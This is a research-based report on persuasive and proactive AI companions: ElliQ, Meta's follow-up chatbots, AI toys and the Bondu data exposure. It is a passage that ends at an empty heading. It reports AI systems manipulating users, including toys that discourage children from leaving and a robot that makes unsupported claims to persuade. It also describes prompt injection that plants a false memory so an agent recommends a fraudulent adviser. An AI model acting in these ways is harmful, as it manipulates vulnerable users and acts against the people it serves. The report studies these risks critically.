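Vonschallen and his colleagues have since put knowledge at the centre of their theory, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. In this model, what the agent knows shapes how it behaves, and its behaviour shapes the person's response. This knowledge may be about the agent itself (its role and personality), the user, or the situation, including facts about the topic. The agent's body is a background condition in the model, along with the difficulty of the task and the room where the conversation happens.

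In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) tested part of this by having ChatGPT write the lines of a robot urging an elderly patient to attend physiotherapy. The patient always gave the same replies, first showing a lack of enthusiasm, then citing knee pain and finally flu. Twenty-seven Swiss adults read five of the conversations and rated whether each of the robot's messages would have convinced them. They saw no actual robot, only text with its facial expressions and speaking speed in brackets.

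Giving the model an assertive and expressive personality made its messages seem more convincing, but only indirectly. The analysis multiplies the effects along each path and adds them up, in standard deviations:

0.323 × 0.735 + 0.288 × 0.175 = 0.29

Personality made the messages seem more assertive and more expressive, and messages with either quality seemed more convincing. Assertiveness accounts for about four-fifths of their combined effect. Including the patient's age and former job had a smaller effect, 0.12. Background information about the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy had no significant effect, though ChatGPT already had information about those benefits.

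This suggests that firm wording matters more than a pleasant expression, but the expressions were only described in brackets, which is a poor substitute for seeing a face. The raters were also judging conversations with someone else, and the study did not test whether anyone would actually go to physiotherapy.

The robot's persistence was sometimes troubling. In most of the 14 conversations the researchers generated, it responded to the patient's knee pain by suggesting that an adjusted session might help, although it had no information to support this. It did stop trying to persuade the patient once they mentioned flu.

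Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel summarise an online experiment that again measured decisions. In it, 113 participants chatted by text with a GPT-4 agent about dividing resources in fitness, nutrition and investment tasks. This time, the agent's knowledge of the user and the situation made people more likely to follow its advice, while an assertive, outgoing personality had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that the study was too small to detect one. Alternatively, an assertive manner may impress onlookers more than it influences the person making the decision.

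Knowledge of the user is the only feature that helped in both studies. Personalisation added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger political experiments, but advice on exercise or savings depends more on the user than political arguments do. A companion's model of its user would contain far more than an age and a former job.

### How a body might add influence

The amount of evidence for the proposed mechanisms varies widely. Two of the mechanisms in the table come from *Embodiment as Sociomaterial Factor in Empathic Agents* (Schmidmaier and Mayer, 2026), a position paper with no experiment of its own.

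| Mechanism | Proposed effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social presence | The user feels that someone is there and applies the manners owed to a person | Mixed: presence increased compliance with an odd request in 2011, but Pepper did not seem more present than a laptop |
| Gaze and gesture | The agent signals attention and liking without words | Scripted robots persuaded better with them, but nobody isolated them in the Pepper experiments with language models |
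| Human-like form | The user credits the agent with emotional skills that it lacks | Schmidmaier and Mayer argue for it but did not test it |
| Constant visibility at home | The robot becomes the usual confidant, and its owner stops noticing the microphones | Schmidmaier and Mayer argue for it but did not test it |

The last mechanism could be the most important. A robot on the kitchen table remains in view after the conversation ends. Schmidmaier and Mayer argue that an owner may get used to it as part of the household and turn to it with her worries before friends or family. She may also come to see it as a companion instead of a recording device. These effects would not appear in an hour with an unfamiliar Pepper in a laboratory, so the null results above are not evidence against this mechanism.

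But people keep their phones within reach for most of the day, even away from home. Ani can send a user a notification at work, which a robot on the kitchen table can't do by itself. To show that a body matters at home, researchers would need to compare robots with equally familiar apps over months. The next section covers a robot that older people have lived with for months, but it also starts conversations, so the effect of its body is hard to isolate.

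### Body, voice or script

Most of what testers disliked about Ani comes from its written instructions and scoring rules. A text chatbot could be just as possessive, count the same streaks and send the same notifications. Chen and Hiniker's participants described jealous companions and unwanted sexual advances in relationships conducted largely through chat, and the most effective reply to a goodbye in De Freitas's experiments was a line of text. A face probably makes Ani's sexual content more appealing, and Ani couldn't undress without a visible body. That may explain part of the product's attraction, but it isn't evidence that users believe or obey Ani more because they can see it.

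Of the three features, voice has the strongest evidence that it does not cause loneliness or dependence, at least for the average user of an ordinary assistant. Its effect on persuasion in a long relationship is unknown. The evidence that a body makes a difference comes mainly from older robots with fixed scripts, and the direct comparison using a language model was too small to settle the question.

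The script is also the easiest of the three to change. An operator has to design, build and ship a robot, but can rewrite its instructions overnight for every owner at once. Someone who buys a robot after a pleasant demonstration can inspect its body, but she can't check what instructions it will follow next year.

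## Agents that speak first: ElliQ and Meta's follow-up messages

ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, starts conversations with its owner several times a day. Meta has tested chatbots that write to people who have stopped writing to them. Meta's chatbots only sent messages, while ElliQ also has a body and a memory, and its maker wants owners to form a lasting relationship with it. ElliQ therefore combines most of the features that could add to an agent's influence. The figures published for ElliQ measure these features together, so it is hard to tell how much starting conversations contributes.

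### A robot that starts the conversation

Intuition Robotics unveiled ElliQ in 2017 and began selling it in 2022. The robot looks like a table lamp with a touch screen. It can't move around, but its top half swivels towards the user and lights up when they talk. It plays music, makes video calls, runs memory games and reminds people to take their medicine. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a woman in Maryland whose ElliQ asks each morning how she slept and remembers that her cat is called Una.

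*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) explains how the robot's software determines when to speak. The software uses a camera and a microphone to sense what is happening in the room. It also takes into account the time of day and the owner's habits, emotional tone of speech and responses to earlier suggestions. Before the launch, the company tested the robot with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 and used the results to adjust how often it spoke unprompted. The company did not publish those results academically.

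New York's Office for the Aging began giving free ElliQ robots to older residents in 2022. By mid-2024 it had handed out roughly 900 at a cost of about $700,000 a year, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). Broadbent and colleagues report that people in the New York pilot used the robot about 30 times a day on several days a week, mostly for activities related to wellbeing. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* gives an example from the state's report of a woman in Harlem who averages four activities a day with her ElliQ, including two stress reduction exercises and a cognitive game.

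### Who measured the loneliness, and how

Most of the published figures come from Intuition Robotics or its customers. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report a survey of people in 15 American and Canadian programmes. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's website, gives a higher figure from what appears to be the same survey. New York's Office for the Aging produced its own figures. The best comparison with a control group tested a different talking robot, BOCCO emo, on people aged 65 and over who lived alone in and around Tokyo (Murayama and Takase, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*).

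| Source | Robot | People | Result | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | ElliQ | 173 | 80% felt less lonely when the robot was with them | No |
| Andruszkiewicz | ElliQ | 173 | "Reduced loneliness" for 95.9% | No |
| New York's Office for the Aging | ElliQ | 107 | 95% found it helpful against loneliness | No |
| Murayama and Takase | BOCCO emo | 68 | Loneliness fell 3.1 points more than in the control group | Yes |

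In New York, 95 per cent of users called the robot helpful in reducing loneliness and improving wellbeing, according to the state's report as quoted in The Star. Users could say that even if the robot helped only a little. Broadbent and colleagues describe the result as "a 95% reduction in loneliness", which would mean that loneliness had almost disappeared. A looser definition of improvement may also explain why the company's figure is so much higher than 80 per cent. When the researchers included people who answered "somewhat better", the share who said their quality of life had improved rose from 74 to 90 per cent.

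The survey went to 278 people, and 173 answered. About 138 of them, or 80 per cent, reported feeling less lonely with the robot. Those who answered had used it on more days than those who did not. In the worst case, where none of the people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share would be 138 of 278, or 50 per cent. The real figure probably lies between 50 and 80 per cent.

ElliQ itself also presented the survey, so some owners may have been too polite to tell the robot that it had not helped. The survey excluded anyone who had owned the robot for less than 30 days, so it would have missed people who returned it after a week. Even if owners feel less lonely while the robot is there, the relief may not last. De Freitas found that a companion app relieved loneliness after each session but had no cumulative benefit.

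Murayama and Takase's trial avoids several of these problems. They randomly assigned 73 people to receive the robot for four weeks or go without it, and 68 finished. Loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell 3.1 points more in the group with the robot (interval 0.4 to 5.9). Wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 25, rose 1.9 points more (interval 0.1 to 3.7). Both improvements are modest, and the lower ends of both intervals are close to zero.

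But people wrote most of what BOCCO emo said. Trained operators worked in shifts to answer participants' messages, and the robot read their replies aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. The robot did speak first, with some automatic greetings and quizzes every morning and evening, but the trial can't separate the effect of these automatic messages from the effect of having a sympathetic person on call day and night.

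There may eventually be better evidence about ElliQ itself, which is already in thousands of American homes. Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults* lists a randomised trial in which participants waiting for their robot would serve as the control group. In 2024, however, Broadbent and colleagues were still calling for randomised trials to establish whether ElliQ works. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Grover and Burt, 2026) describes a newer study at the University of Texas Medical Branch, which is putting the robot in people's homes for about eight weeks to learn what owners find useful and what doesn't fit into their day.

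### Meta's single follow-up

In 2025, Business Insider obtained guidelines that Alignerr, a company that helps train AI models, had written for a Meta project called Omni. According to The Decoder, the project trained chatbots to message people unprompted. Users had built these chatbots as custom characters in Meta's AI Studio, and the chatbots could refer to earlier conversations. For example, a chatbot might message someone on WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram to recommend a film.

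Under the guidelines, a chatbot could write first only to a user who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days. It could send only one follow-up and had to stop if the user didn't reply. Meta confirmed the test and these limits to TechCrunch, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

According to the guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the purpose was to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". The companion apps that De Freitas's team audited tried to keep people from leaving. A follow-up message also serves the operator's interest in retaining users, since it tries to bring them back a few days later, although one polite message about films puts far less pressure on users than a chatbot that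 begs them to stay.

Meta confirmed only that it was testing the follow-ups, and it is unclear whether they became a permanent feature. In September 2026, the company released a more capable product, an agent called Muse (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). Users can name the agent and talk to it in its own app or on WhatsApp. It draws on their Facebook and Instagram profiles, and it can plan trips, book tickets and help them buy things.

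### From sensing to speaking

An agent that speaks first has to work out whether its user wants anything. This takes far more information than waiting for a question, when the agent needs only information about the question's subject. For example, a robot like ElliQ in the kitchen of an 81-year-old widow might need to record that her daughter visits on Sundays.

The robot first senses what is going on through its camera and microphone, which pick up the widow making tea, and also her daughter, a neighbour at the door and a friend on speakerphone. The widow can consent only for herself, and the others haven't agreed to be recorded and may not realise that what looks like a lamp is recording them. A text chatbot records less, but people who confide in one inevitably write about their families and colleagues. Wearable devices extend the problem to strangers. *Meta looks to reassure AI users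 it can be trusted* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to use cute characters and fun gadgets to popularise an AI device that is always recording.

Next, the software infers the widow's mood and routine. Perhaps she sounds flat on Sunday evenings and goes to bed early. The person model now contains something she never told anyone, and it is partly about her daughter. She agreed to a microphone, but that doesn't mean she knows which conclusions the software will draw from it. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders can't tell how ElliQ learns because its software is proprietary. The company updates that software every three or four weeks, so an owner who read the terms carefully last year agreed to a system that has since changed many times.

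To choose a moment to speak, the agent then needs to predict when the widow will be awake, free and willing to talk, which means keeping a record of when she is alone. The prediction may be poor. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* that researchers often train such systems on invented needs, for instance by paying people to act out an emotional problem. A system trained on these conversations may offer help to someone who doesn't want it. At this stage the widow can consent quite specifically, by choosing the hours, the subjects and the number of interruptions she will accept each day.

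When the robot speaks, it adds the message and the time to her record, and anyone in the kitchen can hear what it says. A reminder about heart tablets tells the neighbour something about her health. She could ask the robot to show such reminders silently on its screen. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) also suggests including a "why now" explanation with each message. An honest explanation would have to give any commission as a reason, as well as her low mood.

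The agent observes her response and can record whether she accepts, how she sounds and whether she leaves the room. Even silence is informative, so she cannot decline the conversation without adding to the person model. Other people may also see her answers. ElliQ's makers have designed a weekly report for doctors, which she might well welcome. Meta's users might be less happy with how their chats were reviewed. Fortune (2025) reports that contract workers reviewing them saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

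Finally, the software updates the person model and perhaps its general rules for talking to everyone. If the widow later deletes her record, the system may still retain what it learned from her. The choice of goal matters most at this step. According to Broadbent and colleagues, an owner's "trust" in ElliQ can be measured by the frequency, consistency, depth and variety of her conversations with it. An agent that learns to increase these numbers will count a longer conversation as a success, even if she would have been better off doing something else. Kaur and colleagues argue that engagement is an inadequate measure for this reason.

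Viswanath and Buschmeier, who work on household robots, warn in *Insights for Proactive Agents* that data about routines and preferences makes people reluctant to accept such agents. They recommend giving users more control over that data, which would help the widow but do little for her daughter.

### Rosenberg's feedback argument

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who worked on early augmented reality, argues in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) that feedback of this kind could make conversational agents unusually persuasive. Unlike a television advertisement, which stays the same however the viewer reacts, an agent can try an argument, judge the response from the person's words, voice or face, and change its approach within seconds. Engineers call this closed-loop control, which is also how a thermostat keeps a room at a target temperature, by repeatedly measuring the difference and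 correcting it.

Rosenberg reasons about what the technology makes possible but doesn't test it in an experiment. Some later evidence supports his case. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, a conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. But a conversation has room for many more factual claims, so the extra effect may have come from the amount of argument rather than from feedback.

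Other results fit his argument less well. Personalisation added less than half a point in those experiments, but it should have had a large effect if adjusting to the individual were so powerful. The assistant that Velez and colleagues tested had eight weeks of opportunities to persuade people, but it barely changed anyone's mind about basic income. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive chatbot did obtain most of the personal details it was meant to collect, but only 84 people took part.

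One reason may be that an agent has no reliable way to measure belief. People say "good point" to end an argument, so an agent that adjusts to signs of agreement may get better at getting people to agree without getting better at changing what they think. Sales and replies are much easier to measure, so feedback should work better when the operator wants those. This is a guess, but it suggests that weak effects on political opinion shouldn't reassure us much about shopping or retention.

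None of these experiments tested whether reading a face or a voice gives an agent an additional advantage, which is the part of the argument that applies most to robots. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent a working camera in half of its conversations.

### When silence is worth more

Suppose the widow's robot is deciding whether to suggest a relaxation exercise. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that the suggestion will help, which would be worth 4 to her, and a 90 per cent chance that it will annoy her, at a cost of 1. These numbers are invented, but any proactive agent needs some equivalent of them. If p is the chance of helping, b the benefit and c the cost of annoying her, the expected value of speaking is

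p × b − (1 − p) × c = 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5

The value of silence is 0, so the robot should say nothing. It should speak only if p is above c / (b + c), which here is 20 per cent.

Now suppose that the exercise belongs to a paid course, and that the operator can expect an average commission of 1 each time the robot mentions it. If the operator adds this to the sum, the value becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the robot speaks. Nothing has changed for the widow, who still stands to lose 0.5 on average. With a commission of m, the robot speaks when

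p > (c − m) / (b + c)

When m is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the robot would speak whenever there was any chance of helping her. It would not need to lie to her or even work out that she was vulnerable.

A commission can also change when an agent speaks. If the suggestion has the same 10 per cent chance of helping at noon and at half past ten at night, but the widow is more likely to buy when she is tired, the expected commission might be 0.2 at noon and 1 at night. The total is then −0.3 at noon and 0.5 at night, so an agent following this rule waits until she is tired, as the app with the sleep course may have done on Thursday night. An operator can also gain without a commission, because a higher chance that a user will return to WhatsApp has value, and Meta's guidelines named retention as a goal.

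Meta's limits would reduce the harm from such a rule but wouldn't correct the rule itself. Someone who has sent five messages in two weeks is more likely to welcome a follow-up, which raises p, and a cap of one follow-up means that a bad guess annoys her only once. The "interruption budgets" proposed by Kaur and colleagues work similarly. But the operator can still use the one permitted message for whatever earns it the most.

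Under a better rule, the agent would first calculate the value to the user and speak only if that value is positive. Commissions could then affect, at most, the choice between equally good suggestions. An auditor with access to the system could check this by changing only the commission. If the robot starts talking when the commission goes up, its advice does not track the user's reasons, which was Moti Gorin's test for manipulation. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that when an agent steers a conversation towards a product, the user's preferences should determine the target.

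For ElliQ, the probability p that a suggestion helps might be much higher than 10 per cent. McKnight's Senior Living reports that users accepted 60 per cent of its suggestions. If every accepted suggestion helped, and we keep the invented values of 4 for a helpful suggestion and −1 for an unhelpful one, the expected value would be 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1, or 2.0. But people also accept suggestions out of politeness or boredom. If only a third of the accepted suggestions did any good, p would be 20 per cent and the expected value would be zero. An operator that counts every accepted suggestion as helpful will therefore set its robot to talk too much.

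The right threshold also depends on what the message is about. A warning that might save someone from lying on the floor all night could do hundreds of times more good than a needless interruption does harm, so a robot should speak up even when it is probably wrong. It should be more confident before interrupting someone to recommend a film.

### Memory, outside content and the power to act

A proactive agent holds a detailed record of its user's life. To be useful, it often also reads her email, messages or web pages, and it may be able to book, buy or send things for her. An operator can manage the risk of each ability separately, but when the abilities are combined, text written by a stranger can make the agent access private data and act in the user's name.

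In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants a command in text that the agent will read, such as an email. The language model may follow the command because it receives the user's request, its stored memories and the email as one stream of text, even if developers have marked which parts come from whom. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a message may notice when it does something else, but a proactive agent may read the message at night, when nobody is watching.

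An attacker can do more lasting damage by altering the agent's memory. The planted text could get the agent to save a false note that the widow trusts a certain financial adviser. The note would remain even if the email were gone the next day. Weeks later, the robot might recommend the adviser in its usual friendly voice, drawing on the kind of trust that fraudsters need weeks to build.

Someone who steals the user's password can take over her account without any such trick. He can then read the person model and, if the agent has access to her bank or shopping accounts, may be able to give it orders. A robot adds a camera and a microphone inside the home, and a mobile one could also damage things or injure someone. Robots also tend to stay in use after the company stops supporting them. When Sony withdrew support for its old AIBO dogs, owners worried mainly about repairs. Owners of an internet-connected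 robot would also have to worry about security flaws that nobody was fixing.

Much can be at stake even without a known attacker, as the case of Meta's agent, Muse, shows. When Muse launched, Meta told users that each person's agent and data would sit in a separate virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. Eleven weeks later, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, said he was leading a multistate investigation into reports that Muse had shown people other users' personal details, including bank balances. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta has 30 days to hand over documents, including any about creating a profile or page "for every person in the user's life".

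These are allegations, and an investigation doesn't mean Meta broke the law. If the reports are accurate, the likely cause is a failure to keep users' data separate, rather than planted instructions or a stolen password. The second allegation could matter more in the long run because it concerns people like the widow's daughter. A profile of everyone in a user's life would include people who may never have used Muse and would be unlikely to find out if their information leaked.

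Operators can limit the damage from all these attacks by preventing the part of the software that reads email from spending money, and by making the agent ask before it pays or sends anything. Kaur and colleagues recommend that systems record where each memory came from and let users inspect it, which would help the widow discover that the note about the adviser came from an email. They also propose "permission ladders", in which an agent needs more explicit approval for more serious actions. But approval relies on the user being suspicious, and someone who has lived happily with a robot for two years will probably press yes.

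### Company for people who live alone

The strongest argument for agents that speak first is that some people who need help won't ask for it. Someone who is grieving or depressed may not open an app or ring a friend, so a chatbot that only replies may not reach them. Fortune (2023) describes a woman in New York who had lost her husband of 65 years and wondered whether she "could have made it" through the following months without ElliQ. When she fell, the robot heard her call out and rang her neighbour, then her daughter.

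Other people dislike it. Some of ElliQ's users were surprised or annoyed when it prompted them several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* summarises studies in which people saw proactive features as rude, intrusive or patronising, and sometimes as a threat to their independence. Broadbent and colleagues conclude that ElliQ best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. That seems right, but these people also have the fewest visitors to notice if a robot starts giving bad advice.

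A critic quoted by The Star fears that, at worst, the robot could leave owners not wanting to see their friends. The survey offers some evidence against this, since 56 per cent of respondents agreed that ElliQ helped them connect to other people. But it had no control group to show how their social lives would have changed without the robot. Evidence from chatbots gives some reason for concern, because people who gave up AI for two weeks had more social contact and felt less lonely.

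On balance, ElliQ is more justified in interrupting people than Meta's chatbots were. Its users are often alone, some of its messages concern their health, and in New York a public agency pays for it, so the company doesn't depend on selling them things. But the company still has an incentive to encourage heavy use, because heavy use and the 95 per cent figure help it get the agency's contract renewed. Meta's follow-ups were much rarer and easier to ignore, but they went to people who could already message the chatbots whenever they liked, and were partly meant to bring them back.

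New York could have found out whether the initiative itself does any good. Half of the new owners would receive the ordinary robot, and the other half an identical one that speaks only when spoken to, except in an emergency. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in loneliness, each group would need about

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392 people

or 784 in total, before allowing for dropouts. By mid-2024 the state had already given out about 900.

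## Talking toys and Character.AI: private conversations exposed and sold

A toy with a chatbot resembles ElliQ, but its owner may be three years old. It has a body, introduces itself as a friend and often remembers earlier conversations, and some toys speak unprompted. According to Common Sense Media, children aged five and under can't reliably tell an AI from a real person, so a reminder that the toy is only software, which does little even for adults, would mean almost nothing to them.

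Most of the evidence comes from consumer groups whose adult staff talked to the toys through children's accounts. Their tests show how the toys behave, but not what happens to a child who lives with one. The tests also can't separate the effect of a toy's soft body from the effect of what it says.

### How the toys respond when a child wants to leave

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a report on toy safety every year for four decades. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe its first tests of toys with AI chatbots. They bought four:

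- Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, unrelated to xAI's chatbot
- Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy
- Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a face on a screen
- Robot MINI, which couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test

The researchers set the user's age to five where the toy allowed it. They raised sensitive subjects in short chats and in conversations of up to an hour, told the toys they were leaving, and examined the privacy policies and parental controls.

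Grok and Miko 3 sometimes discouraged users from leaving. When a researcher asked Miko 3 whether he could go, it looked scared, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if the user left, it said it would be "very sad". These responses are much like the farewell tactics of adult companion apps, but Miko 3 also uses a face and a moving body. At other times both toys said goodbye without objecting, and the team didn't count how often each happened.

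When a researcher said he wanted to play with his friends, Miko 3 started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company intended this. It may have been a misheard command, since a Miko 3 also played an unrequested nursery rhyme in Common Sense Media's tests.

Common Sense Media published tests of Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy called Bondu in January 2026. Its staff used accounts for children aged 6 to 13, and both asked set questions and played freely. Miko 3 agreed to talk all night, and acted out a blush when a tester confessed to a crush on it. When a tester raised a worry about overuse, Bondu insisted that it was "real as your friend". When a tester using a six-year-old's account ignored Bondu, it tried several times to restart the conversation.

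The makers also earn money from continued use. Miko 3 gave children virtual gems for playing every day and suggested some activities that required a $14.99 monthly subscription, even if the family didn't have one. Common Sense Media found that some toys promoted as constant companions limited free use to 30 hours a month. This limit, about an hour a day, mainly affects the children who use the toy most, who are probably also the most attached to it. In a poll by the same organisation, 22 per cent of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56 per cent explicitly did not.

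PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026. By then Miko 3 was "much less clingy" and parents could switch its chatbot off, according to *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026). A maker can therefore make a toy less clingy within a year, although it isn't clear whether the criticism prompted the change.

### Unsuitable answers and the makers' replies

In 2025 the Kumma bear gave sexually explicit answers in long conversations and said where to find knives. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models. OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to keep minors safe. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report came out. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, and in the 2026 tests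 Kumma cut off such conversations even when they ran long.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a plastic bunny from another toy maker, Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. After the first failure, Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

It is hard to say how often a child would hear such remarks. Common Sense Media rated 27 per cent of the toys' replies unsuitable, but its testers deliberately raised risky subjects. Among parents whose children used AI toys, only 4 per cent reported an inappropriate remark, but another 33 per cent weren't sure whether the toy had made one.

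### What the toys record

The table shows what Murray and colleagues found about data in 2025.

| Toy | When it records | What the company says it keeps | Who else may receive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Whenever it is on | Transcripts for 90 days, but no audio | Four named companies, including OpenAI and Perplexity |
| Miko 3 | From its wake word until 10 seconds after the user stops speaking | Biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years | Unnamed partners, including advertising partners |
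| Kumma | While the user holds down a button in its paw | No policy found | No policy found |

Grok surprised the researchers by joining nearby conversations, once to comment on another toy. In the 2026 tests, it was still listening whenever it was on. Daily Voice reports that a robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that the company says prevents new ones. A toy can hold a conversation without listening all day, as Kumma does with its button.

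Audio carries a risk that transcripts don't, because it can be used to clone a voice. Murray and colleagues cite an expert who says that three seconds of speech are now enough, and fraudsters have used cloned voices to convince parents that someone has kidnapped their child.

Despite all this recording, parents don't necessarily get good information. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour. A time limit in the paid version restricted part of the phone app but not the robot. Common Sense Media found that Bondu flagged a tester's statements about self-harm for parents to review, but not a later exchange in which the toy gave information about hazardous household chemicals.

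### How strangers could open Bondu's records

In January 2026, a neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker told him she had ordered two Bondu toys for her children and asked whether they were safe. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker recalls that his first impression was good. The company had a safety page and advertised two certifications. He asked a friend, Joel, to look at the servers behind the toy's app.

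About half an hour into his search, Joel noticed an address in the site's security headers, which list the sources a browser may load content from. The address led to what looked like a portal for parents, with a single button for logging in with Google. Joel signed in with an ordinary Google account and reached the console that Bondu's staff used to run the service. Thacker's account worked too. Google had confirmed who the two men were, but Bondu's software didn't check whether they were authorized to use the console.

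The console contained a transcript of every conversation that any child had had with the toy. Thacker counts tens of thousands of sessions. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the number at over 50,000. The console also showed:

- each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes
- the names of family members, and the parents' goals for the child
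- the name the child had given the toy
- the toy's location, estimated from its internet address, and whether it was awake

Anyone logged in could also restart the toys and update their built-in software. A second flaw let people retrieve a child's profile by guessing its ID number.

Joel emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 p.m. on a Saturday and reached the chief executive through LinkedIn an hour later. He sent the full report at 6:44, and the company took the console offline ten minutes later. By the next day it had fixed both flaws, along with others its engineers found in their own review. Its logs showed no unauthorised access except by the two researchers.

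The data was therefore exposed, but is not known to have been stolen. Bondu had also limited the possible damage. It automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, and the console offered no way to listen through a toy's microphone or change what the toy said during a live conversation.

The exposed profiles and transcripts were the toy's person model. As far as the researchers could tell, Bondu's servers gave a language model the child's profile and previous conversations as background for its replies. With this information, a toy can ask about a child's brother by name, and so could a stranger who had the record.

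A toy with a worse memory can reveal less of what a user has told it. In PIRG's 2025 tests, Miko 3 had usually forgotten what a researcher said, including his favourite colour, by the time he asked the next question. Murray and colleagues thought this might make the toy less engaging, but it also made conversations less likely to develop into unsuitable subjects.

A correct login check wouldn't have removed all the risk. Bondu's whole team shared customer support work, so they all had access to the records, and an attacker could have tried to trick or bribe any of them. Thacker wrote that he would probably have bought a Bondu for his own children before this, but the discovery changed his mind about smart toys in general.

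### New York, California and the retailers

King's *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys on 24 November 2026. The moratorium bans making, distributing and selling them in the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) quotes the governor's office as saying that the attorney general will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The law takes effect 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, so it doesn't stop sales for Christmas 2026.

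California's pause starts on 1 January 2027. It lasts four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, and toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that it applies to toys for children under 16.

Some shops acted before either law took effect. Walmart and Macy's did so in mid-November, about two weeks before Amazon, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests showed that the toys were safe. The groups and experts had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

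By 2 December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, according to the campaign group Fairplay. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands now need Amazon's approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys and it was unclear how approval would work. Amazon still sold AI companions marketed to adults, so makers may be able to avoid the rule by relabelling a cuddly toy as a product for adults. eBay had not followed Amazon, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

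### The case against bans

The Toy Association, which represents about 850 manufacturers, opposes moratoriums on sales of AI chatbot toys and would prefer a study of children's safety, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). It has a point about the evidence, since no long-term study has shown that these toys harm children's development. A halt to sales won't produce such a study unless somebody pays for the research, and it will leave researchers with fewer families to study.

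A ban also treats good and bad products alike. PIRG said in 2026 that the filters on Curio's rocket were strong, and FoloToy had repaired its bear. Makers have less reason to invest in such improvements if they can't sell the result. Children may also miss out on benefits. Murray and colleagues mention a study in which a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, though the chatbot was a teaching tool, not a toy. A child who can't have a talking bear may instead use a parent's phone to talk to a chatbot designed for adults.

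R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on AI toys, accepts that truly educational ones could have a place. She supports a pause because the current products are general-purpose chatbots presented as a child's friend. Better filters don't address that objection, because a toy bear that never mentions knives can still tell a four-year-old that it will be sad when she goes to nursery. Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, has decided against an AI Elmo because it might compete with a child's connection to adults.

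On balance, a pause seems reasonable for children of five and under, who can't judge what the toy is and lose little by waiting. It is harder to justify for a twelve-year-old, for whom a push-to-talk button, automatic deletion and a plain goodbye would fix much of what the testers found.

A ban on sales also does nothing about toys already in children's bedrooms or transcripts already on companies' servers. It may even put those transcripts at greater risk, because a company that loses its market may stop paying for security, or go out of business with little left to sell besides its records.

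### Character.AI's users and its creditors

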